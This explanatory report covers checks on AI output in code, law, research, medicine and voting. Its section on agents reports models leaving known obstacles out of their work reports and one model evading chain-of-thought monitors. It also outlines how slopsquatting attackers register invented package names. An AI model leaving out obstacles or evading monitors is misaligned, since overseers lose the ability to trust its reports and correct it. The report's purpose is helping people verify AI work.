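Suppose the housing charity wants a program that sends tenants a reminder when their rent is more than 14 days late. A test gives the program an input, such as a payment that is 15 days late, and compares the result with the expected one. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the result is correct, which in this case is the charity's written rule. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a review of research, explains that an oracle has to capture what the designers intended, not just what the code does. A tester who runs the program and uses its output as the expected result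 has only recorded the program's behaviour, including any bugs.

Testers call the difficulty of finding expected results that do not come from the program itself the *oracle problem*. It is small for the charity, which has a written rule, and much larger for a weather simulation, whose exact output nobody knows in advance. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) describes several ways to judge a program, which would look like this for the charity:

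- **An exact result.** A payment 15 days late triggers a reminder.
- **A property.** No tenant appears on the list of reminders twice.
- **A relation between runs.** Shuffling the rows of the payments file does not change who gets a reminder.
- **A person's judgement.** A caseworker reads the letter and decides whether it is clear and polite.

An oracle can also be too strict. If the program sorts payments by date and two arrived on the same day, either order is correct unless the charity has asked for a particular one. A test that accepts only one order would reject a working program that produces the other.

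### When a model writes both the code and the tests

A model can misread "more than 14 days" as "14 days or more". It then writes code that sends a reminder on day 14 and a test that expects one that day. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code, so it is not an independent check.

Many test-writing tools make this more likely. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviewed 20 approaches to generating oracles and found that 75% of them show the model the program it is testing. The model needs information about what it is testing, but seeing the program also lets it copy any faulty behaviour. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reports that a model became worse at identifying correct expected results when the code it saw contained a bug. When asked to explain one verdict, the model based its explanation on what the code returned rather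 than what it should return.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often generated tests preserve a fault:

1. They took 145 changes that developers had made to three large open-source projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They planted small faults in and around the changed code, 60,780 in all, for example by replacing one comparison with another.
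2. They discarded the faults that each project's existing tests caught. They also discarded those for which a model that could see both versions failed to write a test that told them apart.
3. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass.
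4. They ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct code.

| What the test does | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks in the fault | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Misses the difference | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Does not work | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

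In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that expected the error. When a developer fixes the code, this test will fail and make the fix look like a new bug.

Results in ordinary use may be worse than the table suggests, because test-writing tools usually keep only the tests that pass and so would discard every test that revealed a fault. Of the tests they kept, 21% for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas would treat faulty behavior as correct.

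These percentages apply only to code with a fault that the existing tests have already missed. If one change in 20 had such a fault, and a fifth of the tests kept for those changes locked it in, the overall share would be about 1%. Planted faults only approximate real bugs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better. The direction of the result is much more certain than the exact rates, because tests that locked in a fault outnumbered tests that revealed one by at least three to one in every project. Charoosaei and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which generated tests caught about 25% of faults, but only about 14% when the model wrote the tests from the faulty code.

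The researchers then carried each fault and its test forward through later versions of the project. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced the faulty behavior. This is close to what one would expect, since a test that matches a fault will keep passing until someone changes the test or the faulty code. More worryingly, the developers' own tests rarely exposed these faults later. They did so in 36% of the SciPy cases, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

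The remedy is to get a test's expected results from somewhere other than the code. The tool AugmenTest has the model infer the intended behaviour from documentation and developers' comments, while TiCoder asks the user what they meant. A person can also write the tests from a specification, without looking at the code.

Programmers working separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program from one specification, then ran a million tests on each version. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Having a second person or model write the tests should therefore catch many slips, but fewer of the mistakes that the specification makes likely.

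### Packages that do not exist

Most Python programmers install packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. A model may recommend a package that is in neither registry. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often this happens, using 576,000 code samples they generated with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers found 205,474 different invented names.

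Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected almost 200,000 replies. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Replies with an invented package | Replies with no usable code | Invented package, among replies with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
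| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst in one column and best in another. It invented the largest share of the packages it mentioned, but almost a third of its replies contained no usable code and so could not name a package. When those replies are excluded, it ranks in the middle.

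The commercial models had hardly improved on those of 2024, while DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, had caught up with them. More capable models have since come out, and Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry before they answer. Such searches might remove most of these errors. The problem remains larger in other settings. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested models on packages for the language Go, which programmers often install from an address on the code-hosting site GitHub. More than half of the GitHub addresses the models generated did not exist.

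A check for invented package names can count real packages as invented. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared the names with a list from 2025, so they counted some packages published since then as invented. They also counted correct code as wrong when a package has different names in the registry and in a program, as when a programmer installs "scikit-learn" but writes "import sklearn". When Churilov corrected these mistakes by checking the live registries, every model's rate of invented names fell by about a fifth.

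An invented package is normally a nuisance, because the installation fails and the programmer looks for something else. It becomes a security problem if an attacker gets to the name first. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), attackers can collect the names that popular models invent most often and register them in advance. The attack then works like this:

1. The attacker uploads a malicious package under an invented name. Anyone with an email address can do this, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads.
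2. A programmer asks a model for code, and the model names the package.
3. The programmer installs it, and the attacker's code runs on their computer.

Installing a package is a bad way to check that it is real, because if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and does damage.

People call this *slopsquatting*, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. It works better when a model repeats the same mistake, and better still when several models make it. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names, more than half of which differed from a real package's name by one character. Churilov estimates that a search of this size for invented names would cost an attacker about $1,160.

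Real attacks seem to be much rarer than invented names. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when a model suggested them, people registered 25 over about six months, and Churilov found malware linked to one. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders who registered them to stop attackers from using them. The list of 104 names was accidentally public during that time, but people registered those names no more often than the rest. However, the comparison could have detected only a large increase. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously removed malware.

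About 5% of replies to Python questions named a package that didn't exist. If 1% of such names get registered within six months, roughly one Python answer in 2,000 would name a package that someone has since registered, assuming people are as likely to register rare names as common ones. The risk from one answer is small, but looking up a name takes a minute and a malicious package can steal a company's passwords.

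A package name can be in a registry even if the model invented it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer, partly with prompts designed to mislead them. Half of the names the models invented were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages occupying the name or as lookalikes of real packages. Churilov's count excludes these cases because it includes only names that no package had at the time.

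### One answer, step by step

Suppose the charity asks a model to write its reminder program, which must read payments from the bank's export file, work out how late each one is, and let staff search for a tenant by name. The answer contains code that reads the dates with pandas, a recommended package for the bank's file format, and claims that the code is secure and passes all its tests. The charity's other programs use pandas 2.2, and its developers have "pinned" that version, meaning they have fixed it so that an update cannot change how their programs behave.

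1. **Confirm the package in the registry.** A developer searches PyPI for the exact name before installing anything and finds no such package. If there had been one, the developer would have checked who publishes it, how old it is, and whether the bank's own site links to it. This step catches invented names and crude fakes. It misses a carefully disguised fake and a genuine package that does the wrong job.

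2. **Read the documentation for the pinned version.** The model says that pandas works out the format of each date separately. That was true before version 2.0. Now pandas takes the format from the first date in a column and by default stops with an error if a later one does not fit. This step catches outdated claims. It misses mistakes in the documentation and anything it leaves out.

3. **Run a minimal case.** The developer gives pandas the date 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, and gets 4 March, because pandas assumes that the month comes first unless told otherwise. This step catches wrong beliefs about what a function does, but only for the case that someone tries. With 17/04/2026 the answer would have been right, since there is no month 17.

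4. **Apply type checks and static analysis.** These tools examine code without running it. A type checker reports that one function passes text to another that needs a date. A security scanner notices that the search function pastes whatever staff type straight into a database command. A name like O'Neill could break that command, and someone malicious could type text that deletes records. The tools miss the 14-day error, because "more than 14" and "14 or more" are equally valid code. A security scanner also looks mainly for known patterns, so a clean result does not prove that the code is secure.

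5. **Write tests from the specification.** A colleague who has not seen the code reads the charity's rule and writes three cases. A payment 13 or 14 days late should not trigger a reminder, and one 15 days late should. The program fails the 14-day case, which the model's own test had approved. These tests catch misreadings of the rule, but they miss whatever the rule does not mention.

6. **Have a person review the code.** A reviewer sees that the program records every tenant's name and debt in a file that all staff can open. None of the tests covered this because nobody had thought of it. A reviewer can question the whole design, but may overlook a single wrong character in a long change, especially since people seem to evaluate finished products less.

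7. **Release in stages.** For the first month, the program only produces a list, and caseworkers decide whether to send each letter. They notice that it flags tenants whose housing benefit arrives every four weeks and is not really late. This step catches mistakes in the charity's own understanding of the problem. It may miss rare cases, and errors that nobody sees, such as a reminder that should have gone out and didn't.

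The developers still have to check any explanation the model gives when something breaks. If some payments later go missing from the list, the model's explanation may be that the bank's file contains duplicate rows. A developer can test this by removing only the duplicates and running the program again. If the payments are still missing, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If they reappear, the developer can put the duplicates back and see whether the problem returns, which helps rule out coincidence.

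Mature projects need several of these steps too. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, the existing tests caught 59% of the planted faults in SciPy and 54% in Qiskit, but only 16% in the part of pandas that they studied. Some of the missed faults were harmless changes that no test could have caught, so the real catch rates are somewhat higher. If three checks each caught 60% of errors independently, only about 6% of errors would get past all three. Far more would get through if one model wrote, tested and reviewed the code, because the checks would not be independent.

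### How many developers check?

The best-known recent figures come from a vendor. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers more than 1,100 professional developers, and Sonar sells software that checks code, so it benefits if customers worry about checking. The developers reported the following:

| What developers reported | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of committed code that comes from AI | 42% |
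| Do not fully trust AI-generated code | 96% |
| Always verify it before committing it | 48% |
| Find it more work to review than a colleague's code | 38% |

Almost all the developers surveyed have doubts about AI code, but only 48% always check it before committing it, which means adding it to the project's recorded history, usually so that others can use it. As with chatbot users, the other 52% includes people who check most of the time, and developers can reasonably skip a careful check on a script that will run once. The share who always check is still far higher than the 17.4% of US AI users who said they always verify information. Developers may check more because their tools make it easy and their colleagues will see the result, although the two surveys covered different people and used different questions.

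The 38% is evidence that review adds work, but it does not measure how many hours developers spend on it or whether those hours cancel out the time the model saves. The extra work may arise partly because reviewers can ask a colleague what they were trying to do but cannot rely as much on a model's answer to the same question.

Sonar also reports that users of its product SonarQube were 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. This is weak evidence that the product prevents outages, because companies that pay for a code checker may also test more, employ more experienced developers or release changes more carefully. To measure the effect, researchers would have to assign similar teams to work with or without the tool and count their defects.

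In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues counted defects in AI code directly by having GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, complete 89 programming tasks they had designed around common security weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. The tasks were unusually risky and the model is long out of date, so the rate does not apply to current tools. But the experiment shows why a team should not assume that working code is secure, since a program can do its job and still let an attacker in.

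### An agent's report of its own work

Many developers now give a model a whole task instead of a question. The model works as an agent, editing files and running commands, then reports what it did. If it reports that it fixed the bug, ran the tests and changed nothing else, the team has three more claims to check.

In November 2026, OpenAI compared its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that all three models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, covers this problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

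*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the system card's summary, which refers to "known obstacles". The models left obstacles they had met out of their reports. Hallucination adds something false, but a reader who checks each sentence of a report with this kind of omission may find that they are all true.

Suppose the charity's program has 100 tests, and 12 of them need a data file that is missing. An agent runs the other 88, sees them pass and reports that the tests pass. The developers can catch this without relying on the report:

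- **Read the test program's own output**, which would list 88 tests as passed and 12 as skipped.
- **Run all the tests again on a clean copy of the project**, using a system that the agent cannot change.
- **Look at every file the agent changed**, in case it edited or deleted a test to make the rest pass.

OpenAI has added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, so that it leaves substantially fewer obstacles out of its reports. That should help users, but when a report mentions no obstacles, they still cannot tell whether the agent met any. The finding comes from comparing models on two tests, so it does not show how often agents leave out obstacles in ordinary work.

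Developers could also read the agent's reasoning to see whether it ran into trouble. But according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, which is a reason not to depend on this check. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most. That prediction goes beyond the test results, but either way, a record of the commands an agent ran is better evidence of what it did than the agent's own account.

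### Proofs that a computer can check

For some claims, a team can replace tests with a proof. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it sounds.

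In November 2026, Mowshowitz noted the announcement of a Lean proof, produced via Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Once Lean has accepted a proof, mathematicians can rely on its steps without trusting the author or asking how often the model makes mistakes. A proof also covers every case, not just the inputs that someone tested.

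Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Its conventions can differ from those of ordinary mathematics, so a statement that looks familiar may mean something slightly different. For example, in Lean a number divided by zero is zero, and 3 − 5 is also zero if the author is working with natural numbers, which have no negatives. Readers therefore have to examine the statement and every definition it depends on. They can also have Lean list the axioms behind a proof, which would expose an extra assumption or a gap that the author had marked to fill in later.

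The same applies when programmers use Lean to prove that software is correct. Suppose a model proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement too. The statement being proved must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

The charity's model could likewise prove that its program sends reminders for all payments 14 or more days late, and for no others. Lean would accept the proof, but some tenants would still get their reminders a day early. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the proven statement with the charity's rule.

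## Which checks catch errors in law, research, medicine and everyday decisions?

Programmers can test a model's code by running it, but outside software, people mostly have to compare a model's answer with another source, such as a court's judgment, a published paper or an official web page. The quickest check is to confirm that the cases, papers or websites named in the answer exist. This catches invented ones, but it misses errors in how the answer describes real ones.

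### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It listed 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

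Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. It is not a sample of court filings, and nobody knows how many filings AI has helped to write. The 2,334 cases would be about one filing in 430 if that number were one million, but one in 43,000 if it were 100 million. Collected incidents like these therefore cannot give a rate of error or of harm, but they are useful for learning how errors happen and which checks people skipped.

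The totals also depend on what each compiler counts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). A barrister's tracker for the whole UK, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). A third list, by Axis Intelligence, included a Nebraska appeal with two fictitious citations. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write the passage, and the court did not determine where the citations came from, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

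In a Mississippi contract dispute, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed invented citations. On each side, one lawyer had used an AI tool, and a second lawyer responsible for the filing had not checked its sources. In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four from the case and barred two from the district's federal courts for two years, according to Mississippi Free Press (2026). The fines totaled $8,000, according to *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (Mealey's, 2026). One of the firms already required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but the judge found that a partner there had ignored the policy and used a research tool despite knowing that it was not designed to produce Mississippi case law.

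Any of the four could have caught the invented cases by looking up the citations. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that finds the case a citation refers to, if it exists. Developers can use an automated version to check every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million.

Looking up citations would not have been enough in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. A lawyer used AI to revise a brief and filed it in January 2026. Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but the judge, Will (2026), found that it removed the quotation marks and kept the false statements of law.

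For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for someone else, almost always have financial interests aligned with those they serve. The case is real, but it is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain that principle.

The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, but filed it without reading the cited cases. A junior lawyer and a paralegal were responsible for checking the citations, and the signer didn't recheck them. The court ordered the signer to pay $2,500. It didn't penalize the firm, which had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

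Hicks matches several kinds of legal mistake with the checks that catch them. The table below adds a search for quotations, and what each check misses:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation | A case that does not exist | A real case that does not support the point |
| Search the judgment for the quotation | An invented quotation | A false description without quotation marks |
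| Read the relevant passage | A misdescribed case | A later decision that overturned the case |
| Use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case | A case that is no longer good law | A real, current case used in a bad argument |
| Ask a lawyer who knows the client | A concession that the client did not need to make | Errors in cases that the lawyer has not read |

The last two rows matter more as models improve. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

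The evidence that these checks work comes from individual cases. The opposing lawyers in *Leiske* found the false quotations within days, so a motivated reader could catch them. But court decisions include only errors somebody noticed, so they cannot show what share of errors each check would catch.

Checking also has to produce something that another person can inspect. Langham (2026) reports that one firm, after admitting it had filed AI-written errors, began requiring a PDF of the judgment for every quotation. A colleague can search the PDF for the exact words in seconds. For a paraphrase, the colleague has to read the passage, ideally noting what the court decided before rereading the brief's version. Someone should repeat both checks after the last edit, because a model asked only to shorten a paragraph can change what it says about a case.

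### What courts require, and whether sanctions work

Courts mostly apply a duty that predates language models. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. Delaware's Court of Chancery has a similar rule. Will's order allows lawyers to use AI in court filings but holds that they cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal or a program. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated authority had violated Rule 11, but released one from further sanctions.

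Some judges also require people to disclose their use of AI. In a 2025 case, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found that a motion cited one real case for a point it did not make, and credited another with a sentence that the judge could not find in any case. The judge ordered the litigant to attach a sworn statement to any future filing prepared with generative AI, according to Law360's *Vice Chancellor Warns Plaintiff Over AI-Generated Filings* (2025). A statement like this helps a judge decide which filings to examine closely, but somebody still has to examine them. (These duties cover what people argue in court, while the proposed Rule 707 covers AI output presented as evidence.)

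How a lawyer responds to being caught can affect the penalty. A federal district judge in Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had disclosed the errors quickly and taken full responsibility. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers after nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations in their briefs were defended as typos, according to the law firm Steptoe.

According to Robert, Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a fall of 19% since the first. The fourth-quarter count had reached 117 by late November and will rise. Meanwhile, lawyers' use of AI seems to have grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If other lawyers' use has grown too, invented citations have probably become rarer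 in AI-assisted filings.

Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. Sanctions may also have helped, but the counts are not enough to separate the two causes. A decision can also come long after the error. The Mississippi judge raised concerns about the citations in December 2025 and imposed sanctions six months later. The counts could also fall partly because the remaining errors are harder to notice, such as real cases cited for points they do not support.

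Some lawyers submit fabricated material again after being caught. One of the Mississippi lawyers apologised to the court in January, then submitted more hallucinated material in a Louisiana case two months later. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes lawyers who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more of them. These examples don't show that sanctions fail, because a list of offenders leaves out anyone the sanctions deterred, such as a lawyer who read about the fines and started opening every case.

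### Invented references in research papers

Researchers have the same problem with reference lists. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 13 models each invented between 14% and 95% of the citations they generated. The share in finished papers is far lower, presumably because authors find most references themselves and discard some of the invented ones.

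Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that share from 111 million references in 2.5 million papers:

1. They searched for each title in two large indexes of academic work. For titles with no match, they used a model to remove non-academic sources and correct badly extracted titles, then searched again.
2. They looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.
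3. They compared the share that still had no match with the share before language models were widely used, when most failures came from formatting problems or obscure sources.

They took the increase as their estimate of invented references. These are the results for August 2025:

| Archive | References estimated to be invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
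| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the increase came from papers with a small proportion of invented references, not from a few papers full of them, so readers cannot avoid the problem by skipping papers that look careless.

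Another large study found fabricated references in a far smaller share of papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues, writing in the *Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In Zhao and colleagues' data, that share rose by at least two percentage points, or one paper in 50, in every archive.

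The difference may be due to method. Topaz and colleagues counted references they identified as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues inferred a total from the rise in unmatched titles, some of which may have another cause. The true rate is uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise.

Smaller studies of conferences found the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that confirmed invented references at a computing education conference rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

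A false reference can become harder to detect once a paper containing it appears:

1. An author accepts a model's suggestion without opening the paper, because the title is plausible and the listed authors work in the field.
2. The author posts the manuscript online. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists.
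3. A journal publishes the paper. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.
4. Google Scholar reads the published reference list and creates an entry for the missing work.
5. Another author searches for the title, finds the entry, and cites it too.

Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Their method could also miss some, because it accepts a title as real if Google Scholar consistently shows that several papers have cited it. It would therefore accept an invented title that enough authors had copied.

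A search result does not prove that a paper exists. Whoever cites the paper needs to open it on the publisher's or archive's site and compare its title, authors and year with the reference. Checking only the title isn't enough. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a reference that gave a real title and the correct conference but listed prominent researchers who had not written the paper.

Publishers could automatically check the references in every submission, but a person would have to review the results. In the computing education study, the researchers confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. They were deliberately cautious, so some of the others may also have been fake. Still, a journal that rejected every flagged paper would probably reject many for a misspelt title or an obscure source.

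General rules about AI use address invented references less directly. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after peer review, but the bioRxiv figures suggest that reviewers and editors miss most invented references. According to the title of a 2026 study by He and Bu, which Zhao and colleagues also cite, journals' AI policies "fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing". Even if a policy did reduce AI use, editors would still need to check which references are real.

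Opening the paper also lets the reader catch the more common error, in which a real paper is cited for something it does not say. Zhao and colleagues expect this error to be harder to detect automatically. Sam Illingworth's paper on poetry, for example, was real but did not contain the finding about memory. To catch this kind of error, the reader has to look for the sentence, table or figure that supports the claim. If an author can't point to one, the reference should be removed.

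### When patients ask a model

A model can also fail to help people even when it can produce the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants received medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They listed possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

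| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group were more likely than those using a model to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

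Much of the information was lost in two places. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they were given the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out information needed to identify the condition, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, people's final answers often left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. People's final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%.

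Many people ignored good suggestions, so overreliance was not the main problem. Telling patients to be more sceptical would not have fixed it, and might have made it worse. The first remedy is to write down every symptom, when it started, and any existing conditions and medicines before opening the chat. The second is to ask which possible causes would be emergencies and what signs would distinguish them, then look up those signs on a health service's website or call its advice line.

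Two participants' messages show why the last step matters. Both described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A health service's page on headaches would help here, because a sudden, extremely painful headache is a standard warning sign.

The trial did not test these remedies. The control group's results are some evidence that ordinary searches can work at least as well as a chatbot, though most people in every group still chose the wrong course of action. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may respond with better questions. A developer could not confirm that improvement with exams alone, because the tested models' scores on medical exam questions were a poor guide to how well people did when using them. Simulated patients did better than real people and were not a good substitute either.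 In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compares the testing needed to clinical trials for new medicines.

### When doctors record their own judgement first

Bad AI suggestions can mislead even doctors, who have the expertise to reject them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

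One common routine is to record your own judgement before seeing the model's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. After recording each answer, the physicians saw an answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

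Their judgement of the sources had a strong connection with what they did next:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Reading the sources was a useful check. When most of the physicians judging the sources saw support for CORA's answer, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% on other questions. The difficulty of the questions may explain part of this difference, because the researchers did not assign support at random. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their correct one in 15 of 23 cases, which is a small sample.

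When a source seemed supportive and only one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 disagreements, so it would be a mistake for physicians to resist well-supported advice. A physician who sees a supportive source would do better to ask what it leaves open. A guideline may recommend a drug for a condition without covering pregnant patients, and a textbook passage may describe a rash accurately but fit two diagnoses equally well.

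Every physician in the study answered first, so the study cannot show that answering first improves decisions. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The better argument for answering first is that it reveals disagreements. A doctor who reads the model's answer before forming their own may never learn that they would have disagreed, and so may miss a good reason to check.

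A routine based on this evidence might look like this:

1. Write down the most likely diagnosis, and one finding that would change it, before reading the model's answer.
2. If the model disagrees, open the guideline or paper it cites and find the relevant passage.
3. Check that the passage covers a patient of this age, with these other conditions and medicines.
4. If the disagreement remains, describe the case to a colleague without mentioning either answer.

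In the last step, the colleague's check is more independent because they haven't seen the model's conclusion. The doctor should also confirm any dose in a current drug reference, even if the model's answer matches their own, because both could be based on the same outdated figure. Not every case needs the full routine, which is most useful when a wrong decision could do serious harm and there is time to check.

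### Voting and shopping

No judge or colleague checks the answers to most everyday questions, but many of these questions have an official answer. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the *Washington Post* examined 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. One guide for a Missouri resident included a Senate seat that was not up for election. Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong (Wilkins, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*).

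Wilkins calls the 48% an error rate, but a chatbot that gives no district has not misled anyone. If the chatbot gave no district in all of those cases, it gave one for 52% of requests and a wrong one for about 11% of all requests (0.52 × 0.22). Unlike a list of court cases, this test has a denominator, the number of requests. It does not measure harm, because it does not show how many people acted on a wrong answer or missed a chance to vote. Wilkins also cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information.

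Shopping questions have an added danger, because someone may profit from the error. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands and what their regional websites were. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports how often the answers included a risky site, such as one that impersonated a real shop or sold imitations:

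| Chatbot | Answers that showed a risky site |
|---|---|
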